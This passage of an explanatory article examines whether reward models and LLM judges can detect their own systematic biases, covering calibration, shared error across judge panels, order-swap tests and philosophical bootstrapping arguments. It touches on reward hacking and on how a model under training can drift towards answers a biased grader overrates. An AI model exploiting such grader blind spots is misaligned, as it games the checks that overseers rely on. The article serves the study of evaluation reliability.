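# Whether learned graders and reward models can detect their own systematic miscalibration

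## What a learned grader is and what detecting its own error would mean

A learned grader is a model trained to judge other work, producing outputs such as a score for an essay, a verdict on which of two answers is better, or a probability that a piece of code fixes a bug. Developers of language models rely on such graders because people are too slow and too expensive to read everything a model writes during training and testing. A reward model is a grader that returns a number. A language-model judge, or judge for short, is a language model prompted to score or compare answers, and it can usually give reasons in words. Both kinds make some systematic mistakes, such as overrating long answers. The question here is whether a grader can detect its own systematic mistakes, and what information it would need to do so.

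### How a reward model learns from preferences

The usual recipe starts with comparisons. People see a prompt and two answers and mark the one they prefer. Engineers then take a language model and add a small output layer, so that for any prompt and answer it returns a single score. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the formula that ties these scores to the human choices, known as the Bradley-Terry model. If answer A has score r_A and answer B has score r_B, then

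P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If two answers have equal scores, each has a 0.5 chance of winning. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a chance of about 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives it about 0.95. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the answer people chose. This penalty is 0.31 if the chosen answer was ahead by 1. If it was behind by 1, the penalty is 1.31, and the next training step raises its score relative to the other answer's. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook treatment, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

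A Bradley-Terry reward model's predictions depend only on the differences between scores. Scores of 2 and 1 make the same prediction as scores of 102 and 101, so the raw number has no meaning as a probability, a point that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) also stresses. Scoring all answers too high by the same amount therefore has no effect on the model's predictions, and any error that matters is in how it compares answers. The labels also record only which answer won, not why, so if the labelers tended to pick the longer answer, training fits that tendency as readily as it fits a preference for accuracy.

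Some reward models learn from correctness labels instead. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained a model to read a coding agent's whole attempt at a task and answer YES if the attempt succeeded or NO if it failed. The labels came from running tests. The score is the probability of YES divided by the combined probability of YES and NO, so it can be read as a chance of success.

Developers mainly use these scores in two ways. In best-of-N sampling, they generate several answers and keep the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, they use the score as the reward, and training shifts the model's parameters towards whatever scores well. Developers also use reward models for evaluation. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of conversational models in production, describes using one type of reward model to guide training and two types together to compute win rates.

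### How a judge works

A language model can act as a judge with only instructions and no extra training. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern that most later work follows. Its judge either compares two answers or grades one answer from 1 to 10, and in some cases it also sees a reference solution. The comparison prompt tells the judge to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, to explain its choice briefly, and to end with a fixed label for the first answer, the second, or a tie. The prompt also includes instructions meant to counter the judge's weaknesses, such as "Do not allow the length of the responses to influence your evaluation." If a judge could follow that instruction on request, a good part of the problem would already be solved.

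GPT-4, used as a judge, agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. Developers have since begun using judges in training as well as evaluation. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) reports that the developers of DeepSeek-V4 stopped using separate scalar reward models and had the model under training act as the judge, and that Kimi K2 learned partly from critiques of its own answers. It adds that neither project published whether its judge's scores were calibrated. This is a second-hand account from a company with a rival method. If it is right, the grader and the model it grades now sometimes share every parameter, so a distortion in one is also present in the other.

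### Errors that average out and errors that do not

If a judge compares the same two answers ten times and prefers the first answer seven times, part of its output is noise. Random error shrinks as verdicts accumulate, and averaging a hundred independent verdicts cuts it to a tenth. Lambert mentions a common way to reduce it further, by setting the sampling temperature, which controls randomness in a language model's output, to zero.

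Systematic error follows a rule, so more verdicts don't average it out. A judge that adds 0.2 to the score of every long answer will still be adding 0.2 after a million verdicts. At temperature zero it repeats the mistake without variation, which can look like reliability. In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025) measure noise and bias separately. Their consistency rate is the share of verdicts that stay the same when a judge is run again on identical input. Their robustness rate is the share that stay the same when the input has one biasing change, such as padding or an invented citation. A judge with high consistency and low robustness has little noise and a strong bias.

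### Calibration, and what an average can hide

A grader that states probabilities is calibrated if those probabilities match actual frequencies, so that, for example, 70% of the answers it marks 0.7 are good. Shum and colleagues give an example of miscalibration in which attempts scored 0.9 succeed only 60% of the time. A grader doesn't need to be calibrated to pick the best of several answers, because only the order of the scores matters. Two of their graders were almost equally good at picking but differed threefold in calibration error.

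The standard summary is the expected calibration error. One sorts the verdicts into bins by stated probability, takes the gap in each bin between the average stated probability and the share of answers that were in fact good, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size. *RewardUQ* (2026) applies the same formula to the preference probabilities of reward models. Here is an invented grader with 200 verdicts:

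| Average stated probability | Answers in bin | Good answers | Actual share | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40 | 18 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 0.7 | 100 | 60 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 60 | 45 | 0.75 | 0.15 |

The weighted average is 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.105. This grader is overconfident, and more so at higher confidence levels.

A perfect result on this measure can hide a large distortion. A grader might give 0.7 to 100 long answers, of which 50 are good, and 0.7 to 100 short answers, of which 90 are good. In total, 140 of the 200 answers are good, or 70%, so the expected calibration error is zero. Yet the grader overrates long answers by 0.2 on average and underrates short ones by the same amount. These errors cancel because they fall into the same bin. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) notes this problem for binned measures in general. Finer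 bins would not help here, since all the scores are identical.

This grader gives long and short answers the same score, so picking between them by score amounts to a coin toss, which yields a good answer 70% of the time. Always picking the short answer would yield a good one 90% of the time. The grader's calibration also depends on the mix of long and short answers. If a model under training drifts towards writing only long answers, the grader still gives them 0.7 while the share of good answers falls to 50%.

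Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, study the general phenomenon under the name grouping loss. When cases with different true probabilities share one score, even a perfectly calibrated classifier can be far off on individual cases. They found grouping loss in modern image and text networks, notably when the data differed from the training data. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) uses this idea to define bias. For a group of comparisons, such as those where one answer is longer, the bias is the largest gap in any confidence band between the judge's confidence and the group's human preference rate. Long answers in the example have a bias of 0.2. The paper also proves that a judge can have this bias and still be perfectly calibrated overall. By its formula, the worst case for two equal groups is a judge that always outputs 0.5 and is calibrated only because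 every case in one group is positive and every case in the other is negative.

This is the sense of "systematic miscalibration" that matters most for self-detection. A grader can be right on average and wrong by rule.

### Noticing, naming, correcting

"Detecting an error" can mean three things, and in practice a grader may do one without the others. It may signal that something is wrong with its verdicts without identifying which ones or the direction of the error. It may identify the specific bias, such as scoring long answers too high. Or it may correct its verdicts.

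Detecting only that it is unreliable can help a grader very little. Suppose the grader in the example does this and lowers every score to 0.6 as a precaution. Long answers are now off by 0.1 and short ones by 0.3. The average squared gap has risen from 0.04 to 0.05, and the overall calibration, which was perfect, is now off by 0.1. To do better, the grader must detect that length distorts its scores, and by how much in each group.

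Identifying a bias does not guarantee a successful correction either. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) proposes correcting length bias without human labels by fitting a smooth curve of reward against answer length and subtracting it. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) tested this method. On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, it cut the correlation between reward and length across all answers from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-N sampling chooses among answers to the same prompt, and there the correlation grew in size on three of four leading reward models, with shorter answers now scoring higher. On a set of school mathematics problems, the within-prompt correlation grew in size on all four.

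A judge's bias can also be corrected without anyone naming the group it affects. The method in *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* adjusts a judge's confidence against human labels for many groups at once. A theorem in the paper bounds the remaining bias even for groups nobody specified, provided that the numerical summary of the answers captures the pattern of the error. A corollary titled "What naming a bias is worth" shows that specifying the group explicitly removes the terms in the bound that come from imperfect information about the group.

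### Where the information could come from

A grader, or an engineer checking it, has five possible sources of evidence about a distortion. The long-and-short example is a hard test of these sources.

The first is the grader's own scores. In the example they are all 0.7, so any statistic computed from them would be the same if 0.7 were the right score for both groups. The length correction just described would fit a flat line and subtract almost nothing.

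Self-report is a judge's account of what drove its verdict, given when asked or in its stated reasons. A reward model cannot self-report because it returns only a number. A judge in the example's situation could truthfully report that length played no part in its scores, but this would not reveal its mistake, which was to ignore a feature that correlated with quality.

A perturbation test changes a feature that shouldn't matter and checks whether the verdict changes. Zheng and colleagues swap the order of two answers and count a win only if the same answer wins both times. In one of their cases, GPT-4 preferred whichever answer came first. Two such verdicts contradict each other, which shows without any human label that at least one is wrong. The test requires knowing which features shouldn't matter and making a change that doesn't affect quality. It also catches only distortions that change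 the verdict, so the grader in the example passes because padding an answer leaves its score at 0.7.

If a grader disagrees with other graders, at least one of them is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which one. Agreement is harder to interpret, because graders trained on the same labels or built from the same base model may have a shared error, meaning the part of the error common to the whole panel. Taking a vote among them doesn't remove it.

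The fifth source is an outside anchor, meaning information about true quality that does not come from the grader, such as human labels, a proof checker or a measured result. In the example, a modest number of labels would do. Someone who checked 20 long answers by hand would expect 14 good ones at the stated 0.7 but find about 10, a shortfall of roughly two standard deviations. How the labels are used also matters. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) describes fitting a correction on a small set of trusted labels, using either the judge's score alone or the score together with other features such as length. In the example, a correction fitted on the score alone would leave 0.7 unchanged, while one that included length would return 0.5 for long answers and 0.9 for short ones.

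### The claim under examination

A familiar argument holds that a grader with impaired judgment cannot detect the impairment by itself, because it has to check its verdicts with that same judgment. Whatever made a padded answer look thorough on the first reading makes it look thorough on the second, so the grader confirms its verdict, and further checks make it more confident but no more accurate.

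The argument assumes that every check available to the judge uses the impaired faculty, and that the impairment biases the check in the same direction as the verdict. Both assumptions seem plausible when the judge rereads an answer. They are less obvious for an order swap, where the judge only has to detect that its choice changed, a task that depends less on assessing quality. A strong version of the claim is that no source of information can reveal the error to the judge that has it, while a narrower version is only that looking again cannot. Outside anchors such as human labels do not immediately refute the strong version, because the judge still has to interpret them, and one that strongly favors long answers may treat the labels as mistaken.

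## Mathematical results on finding bias from scores alone

The argument that impaired judgment cannot check itself has a precise counterpart when the only evidence is the scores. If all the graders on a panel share an error, nothing computed from their scores can reveal it. The two-line proof also shows what kind of extra information would help, and some of that information is easy to obtain.

### The identification limit

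Suppose several graders score the same answers to a prompt. For each answer,

score from grader j = true quality + error of grader j.

An observer sees only the left-hand side. Now take any function h that attaches a number to each answer, for example a number that grows with length. Add h to the true quality and subtract it from every grader's error:

(true quality + h) + (error of grader j − h) = true quality + error of grader j.

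The two accounts differ about which answers are good and how biased the graders are, but they predict identical scores, so no statistic computed from the scores can distinguish them. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) states this as a proposition. The preprint dates only from August 2026, but readers can check the algebra themselves. The proposition requires h to average zero over the candidate answers to a prompt. The paper counts any constant shift separately, since adding the same amount to every answer doesn't change which one wins.

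A biased grader and an unbiased one can produce the same scores. For example, if a short, a medium and a long answer have true qualities of 6, 5 and 4, a grader that adds 0, 2 and 4 points for length will score them 6, 7 and 8. An unbiased grader would give the same scores to answers with true qualities of 6, 7 and 8. Someone who keeps the top-scoring answer gets the long one, which is the worst of the three in the first case and the best in the second. Adding more graders with the same bias doesn't help distinguish the two cases, because they would all give the same scores.

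One account can still be more believable than the other despite this result. An engineer who has read the long answer and found it full of errors has good reason to prefer the first account, but that reason comes from reading the answer, not from the scores.

### The same limit for pairwise comparisons

One might hope that enough pairwise comparisons between long and short answers would isolate a length bias. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, show that they would not. They take the Bradley-Terry model and add two terms for bias:

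P(first answer wins) = σ(θ_a − θ_b + c(x_a − x_b) + κ).

Here θ is the quality of an answer, x is a feature such as its length, c is how strongly the judge rewards that feature, and κ is how strongly it favours whichever answer comes first. Raising every θ by δx and lowering c by δ leaves θ + cx unchanged, so every predicted win rate stays the same. The comparisons therefore determine only θ + cx, the apparent quality.

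The team confirmed this on 48 sets of verdicts from real judges. For each possible value of c, they fitted the rest of the model as closely as they could. The best fit was equally good for every value, to four decimal places, even with 26 times as many comparisons. They acknowledge that this impossibility was already known in psychometrics, where the same problem arises in separating a test item's difficulty from a fixed property of the item. They object that people who correct judges for length report the coefficient as if they had measured it.

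Software for fitting such a model still returns a value for c, because the usual method includes a prior, here a mild preference for small values of θ and c. Xu and colleagues show that the prior shifts into the bias term whatever part of apparent quality rises with length. In the example above, scores rise by 1 for each step in length. With a weak prior on c, the correction subtracts that whole slope and returns 7, 7 and 7. This removes only half the bias if the true qualities were 6, 5 and 4, and erases every real difference if they were 6, 7 and 8. The length correction in the previous section also assumes that length and quality are unrelated.

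The assumption is sometimes good enough for the correction to help. On a benchmark built so that length was unrelated to quality, the correction raised the share of the true top five that five biased judges recovered by 0.20 to 0.32. The benefit shrank as the correlation between quality and length grew, and the correction did harm once the correlation passed a threshold, which ranged from 0.22 to 0.60 depending on the set-up. The correction helped on LLMBar, a benchmark of pairs in which the worse answer looks better, and hurt on two datasets that were more ordinary. The user could not have told from the comparisons alone whether it would help or hurt.

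### Shared error and disagreement

Adding more graders helps with one part of their error and leaves another part untouched. Let a panel have J graders, let each grader's error have variance σ², and let the average correlation between two graders' errors be ρ. The error in the panel's average score then has variance

σ² × (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).

Define disagreement as the average squared distance between the graders' scores and the panel's average. Its expected value is

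σ² × (1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J.

The two expressions add up to σ². For a given amount of individual error, whatever doesn't show up as disagreement ends up in the panel's average. For five graders with σ² = 1:

| Error correlation | Variance of the panel's average error | Expected disagreement | Effective number of graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 5.0 |
| 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 1.1 |

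As the shared error grows, the graders on a panel disagree less. An engineer who treats low disagreement as a sign of reliability will therefore trust the last panel most, even though its average is the least accurate of the three.

To see why, suppose each grader's error is the sum of a shared part c and a private part u. Averaging the scores of J graders divides the variance of u by J but leaves c unchanged. Disagreement depends only on u, because c shifts every score equally and so cancels when scores are compared. In the middle row of the table, c has variance 0.6 and u has variance 0.4, so averaging even a thousand graders would leave an error variance of about 0.6.

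Estimating the correlation between graders' errors from their disagreement, and correcting for it, requires knowing σ², the variance of an individual grader's error, which can't be measured without knowing true quality. For example, a disagreement of 0.32 among five graders is equally consistent with σ² = 1 and a correlation of 0.6, σ² = 0.4 and no correlation, or σ² = 4 and a correlation of 0.9. The error variance of the panel's average is 0.08 in the second case and 3.68 in the third, or 46 times as large.

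High disagreement is also ambiguous, because these formulas assume that no grader on the panel is consistently harsher than the rest. A grader who takes two points off every answer raises the disagreement without changing which answer scores highest.

### How many graders a panel is worth

The last column of the table converts correlation into a head count. The formula comes from survey statistics:

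effective number = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ).

The effective number of graders is the number of independent graders whose average would be as precise as the panel's. As the panel size J grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between graders, but never exceeds it. With a correlation of 0.6, the effective number stays below 1.7 however large the panel is.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how correlated the errors of nine models from seven developers were. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, on items with 100 human labels each. The average error correlation was 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. A larger panel with the same correlation would be equivalent to at most about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best single member 71.8%. All nine agreed on 319 of the 1,000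 items and were right on 90.9% of those, whereas independent judges of the same quality would almost always have been right when they all agreed. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items.

More accurate graders aren't necessarily more independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found that ten judges built from small open models were worth about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies, were far more accurate, at 91% to 93%, but their remaining errors had a correlation of 0.56, and the three together were worth only 1.4 independent judges. This correlation doesn't seem to arise just because the leading models all fail on the same hard items, since adjusting for difficulty, as measured by the small models' results, left it almost unchanged on that benchmark.

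Both teams computed these correlations from errors, and identifying an error requires a trusted label, so a panel cannot work out its effective number from its own votes. Hossain and colleagues also constructed a case in which the effective number is misleading. They kept the judges' votes unchanged and reversed the reference labels on pairs where judges with a strong position bias had chosen the answer originally labeled worse, which made the majority wrong on nearly all of those pairs. As they raised the share of reversed labels to 20%, the correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07 and the implied effective number rose from 3.4 to 6.0. The precision of the decisions with the strongest support dropped from 0.897 at 5% reversed to 0.791 at 20%. A single average correlation can't distinguish errors that the whole panel shares from errors that a few members share, and the second kind can still change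 the panel's decision.

### A method that seems to escape the limit

*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to combine judges that separates quality from shared distortions without any labels. This is consistent with the limit, although it appears to contradict it.

Their method relies on differences in how strongly judges respond to a distortion. Suppose one judge adds 1 point for each step in length and another adds 3. The gap between their scores grows by 2 points per step, which affects the correlations between scores. The method can recover that difference, but not the two bonuses themselves. Bonuses of 0 and 2, or of −1 and 1, would produce the same scores if true quality shifted to compensate. The method therefore can't detect the bias that the two judges share, which is consistent with the limit.

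The method fills this gap with assumptions. For continuous scores, its main guarantee holds if the hidden factors are independent and their patterns of influence across the judges are orthogonal. If every judge responded equally strongly to quality, orthogonality would require their responses to length to sum to zero, with some judges favoring length and others penalizing it. Even when the assumptions hold, the method recovers a set of factors without identifying which one is quality. By default, it picks the factor with the strongest influence on all the judges, which works if quality is the main influence on their scores. Where that is doubtful, Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings.

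They report error reductions of up to 26.8% across 12 benchmarks, so the assumptions must often be roughly right. In Afrin and Shihab's test on a panel of five graders, the method chose answers no better than a plain average did, but the model writing the answers solved only 3% of the problems, so there were few correct answers to choose. Such a method is most needed when all the graders on a panel favor longer answers about equally, but in that case the default rule may treat length as quality.

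### Logical alarms

Disagreement between graders limits how accurate they can all be, though it can't measure an error they share. Suppose two graders each mark 100 pieces of work as right or wrong, and they disagree on 30. Exactly one of them is mistaken on each of those 30, so together they have made at least 30 errors. If both were more than 85% accurate, each would have made at most 14 errors, for a total of at most 28. At least one grader is therefore at or below 85%. In general, two graders who disagree on a fraction d of items marked right or wrong cannot both have an accuracy above 1 − d/2. This holds without labels, knowledge of the subject or any assumption that the graders are independent.

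Corrada-Emmanuel, Parker and Bharadwaj (2024), in *A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers*, turn this kind of reasoning into a general procedure. The user sets a minimum accuracy. For every possible make-up of the unknown answer key, the program checks whether all the graders could meet the minimum, given how often each of them gave each verdict. If they couldn't under any make-up, the alarm goes off. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*, applies the procedure to language-model judges and points out that it produces no false positives, so whenever the alarm goes off, at least one grader is below the minimum.

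That guarantee holds only if a correct answer key exists. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) notes that the alarm shows only that no answer key is compatible with all the graders meeting the standard, possibly because the questions have no right answers. The alarm also doesn't show which grader is at fault.

His worked example uses 25 comparisons from Zheng and colleagues' benchmark and two graders. GPT-4 chose the first answer 4 times, the second 18 times and a tie 3 times, while the majority vote of the people who built the benchmark chose them 5, 10 and 10 times. He reports that any required accuracy above 46% on each type of item would set off the alarm. That figure looks too low. If the answer key had 6 firsts, 16 seconds and 3 ties, GPT-4 could be right on 4, 16 and 3 of them, and the human panel on 5, 10 and 3. Both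 would then exceed 60% on every type. The alarm's logic still holds, but in this example it is much less sensitive than he claims.

The larger weakness is that agreement never triggers the alarm. Two graders who agree on all 100 items may both be right on all of them, half of them, or none. The three papers all acknowledge this. It is the identification limit again, applied to right and wrong verdicts, and it makes the alarm least useful against the distortions that matter here. A panel trained on the same labels, with the same bias toward long answers, will agree and stay below any threshold.

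Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues show that if graders' errors are independent, one can solve for their accuracies exactly, but two solutions remain. For example, two independent graders agree on 82% of items whether they are each 90% accurate or each 10% accurate, since 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 in both cases. To tell which solution is correct, someone has to know that the graders are better than chance, or check an item by hand.

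### What swapping the order adds

The limit gives way once the observer knows something about quality that the scores don't contain. Order is the simplest case. Suppose a judge picks answer A in 70% of runs when A comes first and in 40% of runs when A comes second. Write p for its underlying preference for A and b for the advantage of coming first:

p + b = 0.70
p − b = 0.40

Half the sum gives p = 0.55 and half the difference gives b = 0.15. The judge slightly prefers A, by 0.05 over an even split, and its position effect is three times that size. From the first set of runs alone, the 0.70 could have reflected either a strong preference for A or a bias toward whichever option comes first. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) makes the same point about survey-style comparisons, where running each pair in only one order mixes position bias with real imbalance between the slots.

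In *The Format is the Filter*, Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) write the equations in terms of the margin in favour of the first slot, which is q + b in the original order and −q + b after the swap. Swapping the answers reverses the sign of the answer preference q but leaves the slot preference b unchanged, so the two can be separated.

Adding an order effect directly to a probability works well near the middle of the scale but badly near 0 or 1, where the probability has little room to move. Suppose the judge picks A in 99% of runs when it comes first and in 60% when it comes second. Averaging the two probabilities gives a preference for A of 0.80. The Bradley-Terry model adds log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), instead of probabilities. Averaging the log-odds and converting back to a probability gives 0.92. *DIAL* (2026) uses log-odds, with a separate order effect for each judge.

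The log-odds version can find the order effect even when no pair appears in both orders, and *DIAL* covers this case in its conditions for identification. For example, a grader might see A before B, B before C, and C before A. If every answer has a single quality score s and the order effect is b, the log-odds for the first answer in the three comparisons are s_A − s_B + b, s_B − s_C + b, and s_C − s_A + b. These add up to 3b because the quality scores cancel.

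A more direct check is to have a judge compare an answer with itself, since any verdict other than a tie can only reflect position. Gondara and colleagues did this 4,000 times with each of three judges, and one judge failed to call a tie in more than half of the comparisons.

Each of these calculations needs an assumption that the verdicts don't supply. In the first example, the data would also fit perfectly if the judge had no bias and A really were the better answer when it comes first and the worse one when it comes second. In the notation of the limit, h would then depend on order. People reject this explanation because they know, independently of the scores, that an answer's position doesn't change its quality, and few assumptions of this kind are more secure.

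A language model judge could also know that order is irrelevant. If it received its own verdicts in both orders, it could, with enough runs, estimate its position bias and remove it. The strong version of the claim, that nothing can reveal an error to the judge that has it, is therefore false for position bias.

### Why length is harder than order

In theory, the same method works for length. An evaluator can rewrite each of the three answers with scores 6, 7 and 8 at a different length, keeping the content the same. If the score rises by 2 for every step in length, the bonus is 2 per step, and the true qualities were 6, 5 and 4. If the scores don't change, the true qualities were 6, 7 and 8. Xu and colleagues call this a paired rendering design. In their tests, it turned the perfectly flat fit into one that strongly favoured a particular value of c. It was the only design they studied that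 did so without a prior or trusted labels.

The test assumes that two versions with the same content are equally good, which people can reasonably dispute. An example or a caveat makes an answer longer and may make it better. A faithful paraphrase at twice the length may be worse for a reader in a hurry and better for a beginner. If the longer version is better, the test counts the judge's correct preference for it as bias.

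The measured bias also depends on how answers are rewritten. GPT-4o-mini, one of the judges in the study, preferred the more elaborate version in every pair with equal content. But when Xu and colleagues lengthened answers with obvious filler, judges marked them down. Someone who tested only with filler would have concluded that the judges had no bias towards length, or a bias against it.

Each such assumption rules out only the distortions it concerns. If order is known to be irrelevant, h must be the same for both orders, but it can still depend on length, tone, confidence or anything else in the text. A judge can therefore pass every order-swap test and still have an arbitrarily large length bias. Somebody has to think of a feature before this method can find a distortion that depends on it.

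### Noisy anchors

An outside anchor addresses the limit by supplying an estimate of true quality. If the estimate were perfect, subtracting it from the scores would give the errors. Real anchors are noisy, however. Zheng and colleagues found 80% agreement among people. By the arithmetic of the logical alarm, two experts who agree at that rate when marking right-or-wrong items cannot both be more than 90% correct.

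Afrin and Shihab model the anchor as true quality plus noise η. Subtracting the anchor from a grader's score then leaves the grader's error minus η. Because the same η enters the result for every grader on the panel, the anchor's noise is indistinguishable from an error that all the graders share.

The five graders discussed earlier have an error correlation of 0.6, and their average has an error variance of 0.68. If they are measured against an anchor with independent noise of variance 0.5, the error variance of their average appears to be 1.18 and the correlation appears to be 0.73. Their disagreement can't reveal the problem, because η cancels in every difference between graders and the disagreement stays at 0.32. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, randomly reversing 1% to 10% of the trusted labels moved the estimated correlation only from 0.208 to 0.226, so occasional labelling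 errors seem tolerable.

An anchor that shares the graders' bias is worse, because it hides the error instead of exaggerating it. Suppose a stronger judge is the anchor for the three answers above and also adds 0, 2 and 4 points for length. It then gives the same scores as the grader, 6, 7 and 8, so every difference is zero and the grader appears to be perfect.

### Two anchors

Independent noise has a remedy. Use two anchors with noises η₁ and η₂, compute the panel's error against each, and average the product of the two results over many answers. With e for the error of the panel's average score, the product is

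(e − η₁)(e − η₂) = e² − eη₂ − eη₁ + η₁η₂.

If all three quantities average zero and are independent, the last three terms average to zero and only e² remains. In the example, this recovers the true value of 0.68 however noisy the anchors are. In Afrin and Shihab's simulations, the estimate stayed within 0.002 of the true value at every noise level.

The argument now depends entirely on the anchors being independent. If both anchors are people who like long answers, η₁ and η₂ rise and fall with e, and the calculation goes wrong in the same way as before. Afrin and Shihab recommend anchors that work by different mechanisms, such as an exact checker paired with a model. A pair of models from different families did not look like a reliable substitute. Their rankings of answers had a correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where an anchor is most needed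 because no exact checker exists.

The method also needs a lot of data to give a guarantee. On the mathematics problems, Afrin and Shihab used 80 pairs of answers to bound the panel's error variance. The typical estimate was 0.017, but the allowance for sampling error was about 0.61, so the bound was too loose to be useful. They calculate that reducing the allowance to the size of the estimate would take about 100,000 pairs.

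Xu and colleagues propose a more modest test that needs fewer labels. It uses a handful of trusted labels only to decide whether a particular correction, for a particular judge and task, brings the ranking closer to those labels. With at least 10 labelled items, the test never switched on a harmful correction in 6,000 decisions, though their sample only supports a rate below about 6%. The test doesn't measure the size of the bias, and it can only assess a correction for a feature that someone has already named.

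## Philosophical arguments about checking a faculty with itself

Swapping the order of answers can expose a grader's bias because we can know that order is irrelevant without being able to judge quality. Philosophers have studied the harder case, in which the only way to test a faculty is to use it. They write about people and ideally rational agents, and some conclude that a rational agent must be confident that its own judgments contain no systematic error, which is a stronger claim than the identification limit.

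### The gas gauge

In an example Jonathan Vogel gave in 2000, a driver named Roxanne trusts her gas gauge without ever checking it against the tank. She sees that it reads "F" and concludes that the tank is full. From these two beliefs she deduces that the gauge matched the tank this time. After doing this every day for months, she has a perfect record of matches and infers that the gauge is reliable. Epistemologists call this reasoning bootstrapping.

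Vogel was arguing against reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Roxanne's gauge happens to be reliable, so under reliabilism her beliefs about the tank are justified, and so is what she infers from them. In 2002 Stewart Cohen described a wider "problem of easy knowledge", which affects any theory that lets a source justify beliefs before the believer has a reason to think the source reliable.

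*Bootstrapping, Defeasible Reasoning, and A Priori Justification* (Cohen 2010) gives a later version of the example that is closer to a grader's situation. A person tests his colour vision by looking at coloured cards. He takes each card to have the colour it appears to have, so he records a match every time. If red things always looked green to him, his score would still be perfect. Cohen does allow that the test gives some evidence that his vision works, because the colours could have seemed unstable and didn't. Likewise, rereading an answer tests a judge for noise but not for length bias.

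What exactly is wrong with Roxanne's procedure? Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, answers that it is a "no-lose investigation". An investigation of a claim is no-lose if three things hold before it starts:

1. The investigator has no justification for believing the claim.
2. She knows that the investigation will not justify her in rejecting it.
3. She knows that if the claim is true, the investigation will justify her in believing it.

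He illustrates this with a king who has heard an unreliable rumour that a visiting jester is a ladies' man. The king orders the jester to describe his conquests truthfully if he has any, and to invent convincing ones if he doesn't. The jester really is a ladies' man and tells true stories all evening. It would be absurd for the king to count the stories as evidence for the rumour, since he would have heard equally convincing ones either way.

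A probability calculation gives the same result. If Roxanne starts with a probability of 0.5 that her gauge is reliable, a hundred matches leave it at 0.5, because her method guarantees a match whether or not the gauge is reliable. Comparing the gauge with a dipstick can give her evidence. Suppose a reliable gauge agrees with the dipstick 95% of the time and a faulty one 50% of the time. Each agreement then multiplies the odds that the gauge is reliable by 1.9, so ten agreements multiply them by about 613 and raise her probability above 0.998.

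Vogel had considered this diagnosis and doubted it, because the process by which people know they are conscious can never produce a negative result, yet nobody thinks it defective. Titelbaum replies that a person never goes from lacking justification for believing she is conscious to having it, so the case does not meet his first condition.

Philosophers also disagree about which step in the reasoning to reject. Vogel proposed that nobody can use a rule to justify believing that the same rule is reliable. Cohen objects that Vogel's wording also bans any belief that supports the conclusion, including the initial belief that the card is red. Titelbaum shows that the problem disappears for anyone who can always tell when she lacks justification for a belief. If the gauge were faulty, such a person would notice that she had no justification for thinking it reliable. Because she knows that a reliable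 gauge would have given her some, she could conclude that it was faulty. We cannot assume that an impaired judge has this ability.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* describes a more permissive view, defended by William Alston. If people can have justified perceptual beliefs without first showing that perception is reliable, they can justifiably accept the premises of a track-record argument and use it to support their trust in perception. This view has some merit, because even reading a dipstick requires eyesight, and a demand for checks that use no questionable faculty would rule out every check. But a check on a grader can meet a weaker demand, that its result depend on whether the suspected bias is present. Neither Roxanne's record nor a rereading for length bias meets that demand.

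### Why probabilities recommend themselves

Roxanne merely lacks evidence against her gauge, but David Lewis's *Immodest Inductive Methods* (1971) gives a reason to expect a sensible method of forming beliefs to favour itself. Such a method can be used to estimate the accuracy of methods, including its own. Lewis called a method immodest if it rates itself at least as accurate as any rival, and argued that only immodest methods are reasonable to adopt. A method that rated a rival higher would be like a consumer magazine that recommended a competing magazine as more reliable.

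The Brier score makes this concrete. It penalises a stated probability by its squared distance from the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the answer is good and 0 if it isn't. If a judge believes that an answer has probability b of being good and reports r, its expected loss is

b(1 − r)² + (1 − b)r² = b(1 − b) + (r − b)².

Only the last term depends on the report, and it is smallest when r = b. A judge that believes 0.8 therefore expects a loss of 0.16 from reporting 0.8 and 0.20 from reporting 0.6. The right-hand column below gives the average loss if only half of such answers are actually good:

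| Report | Loss expected by a judge that believes 0.8 | Average loss if half are good |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
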